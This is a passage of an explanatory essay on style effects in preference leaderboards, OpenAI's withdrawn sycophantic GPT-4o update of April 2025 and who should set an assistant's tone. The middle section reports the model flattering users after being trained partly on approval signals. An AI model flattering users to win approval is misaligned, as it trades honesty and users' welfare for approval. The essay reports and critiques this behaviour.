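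The method extends the Bradley–Terry model. Alongside each model's strength, it estimates how much an advantage in each style feature helps:

log-odds that the first response wins = strength gap + (coefficient × style gap) for each feature

A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the regression because newer models seemed more expressive. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, far above headings (0.029), lists (0.020) and bold text (0.014). Between equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length on the regression's scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, compared with 50.7% for the same advantage in headings. Very positive language helped slightly (0.029), while neutral and negative language hurt. Emoji had almost no effect.

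These coefficients don't show that length fooled voters, because a longer answer may contain more of what they needed. Some people also like headings. Removing the effect of style implies that it shouldn't count, so the adjusted ranking is partly prescriptive even though voters only gave their own preferences. Operators also have to choose which effects to remove. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

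### What the GPT-4o episode shows

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-known case of using user approval as a training signal. Before launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no specific test for it. OpenAI launched the update based on users' approval, and later said this was "the wrong call".

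The episode shows that users can approve of behaviour that the developer's standard discourages. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who had internalised the Model Spec, and they noticed something that the numbers did not show. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over personality problems even when user tests look good.

It is unclear how much thumbs-up clicks were to blame. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment" and gives no figures on how much weight the clicks carried or how much more sycophantic the model became. Other changes, such as the use of fresher data and changes to memory, had also looked beneficial on their own.

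*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. But it also listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models, so the company evidently saw some value in them. OpenAI's later account adds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Flattery isn't purely a matter of taste, either, because it can do harm when it encourages impulsive actions. The episode is therefore a strong argument against letting approval override honesty or users' welfare, but it gives little reason to avoid using approval to decide whether a toast should be dry or sentimental.

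### Who chooses the voice?

Coyne argues that developers have no moral duty to consult anyone else about an assistant's style. Whether it should sound excited or neutral has no objectively correct answer, and the developer owns the product, has a reputation to protect, and may have an interest in free speech. Coyne concedes, however, that raters may know more than developers about what customers want.

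A house style also makes labels more consistent, as any prescriptive standard does, because raters can apply a rule against exclamation marks or opening compliments regardless of their own taste.

Coyne's argument is convincing when the assistant speaks in its own voice, since a company can reasonably decide how its assistant greets people. It is weaker when someone asks for a toast to read out at a colleague's retirement. The toast should be in the user's voice, and the company has much less claim to decide how the user sounds.

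A company can choose the voice of its own product, but users won't necessarily like it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It planned to let users choose from several default personalities and adjust the assistant's behaviour with real-time feedback. Still, PRISM-X suggests that a default trained on a diverse group's ratings can serve people nearly as well as a personal model in ordinary conversation.

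Letting users choose a tone would also let the developer ask raters which toast better fits the dry tone a user requested, rather than which toast they prefer. A rater who can't stand dry humour may still be able to tell which of two dry toasts is better.
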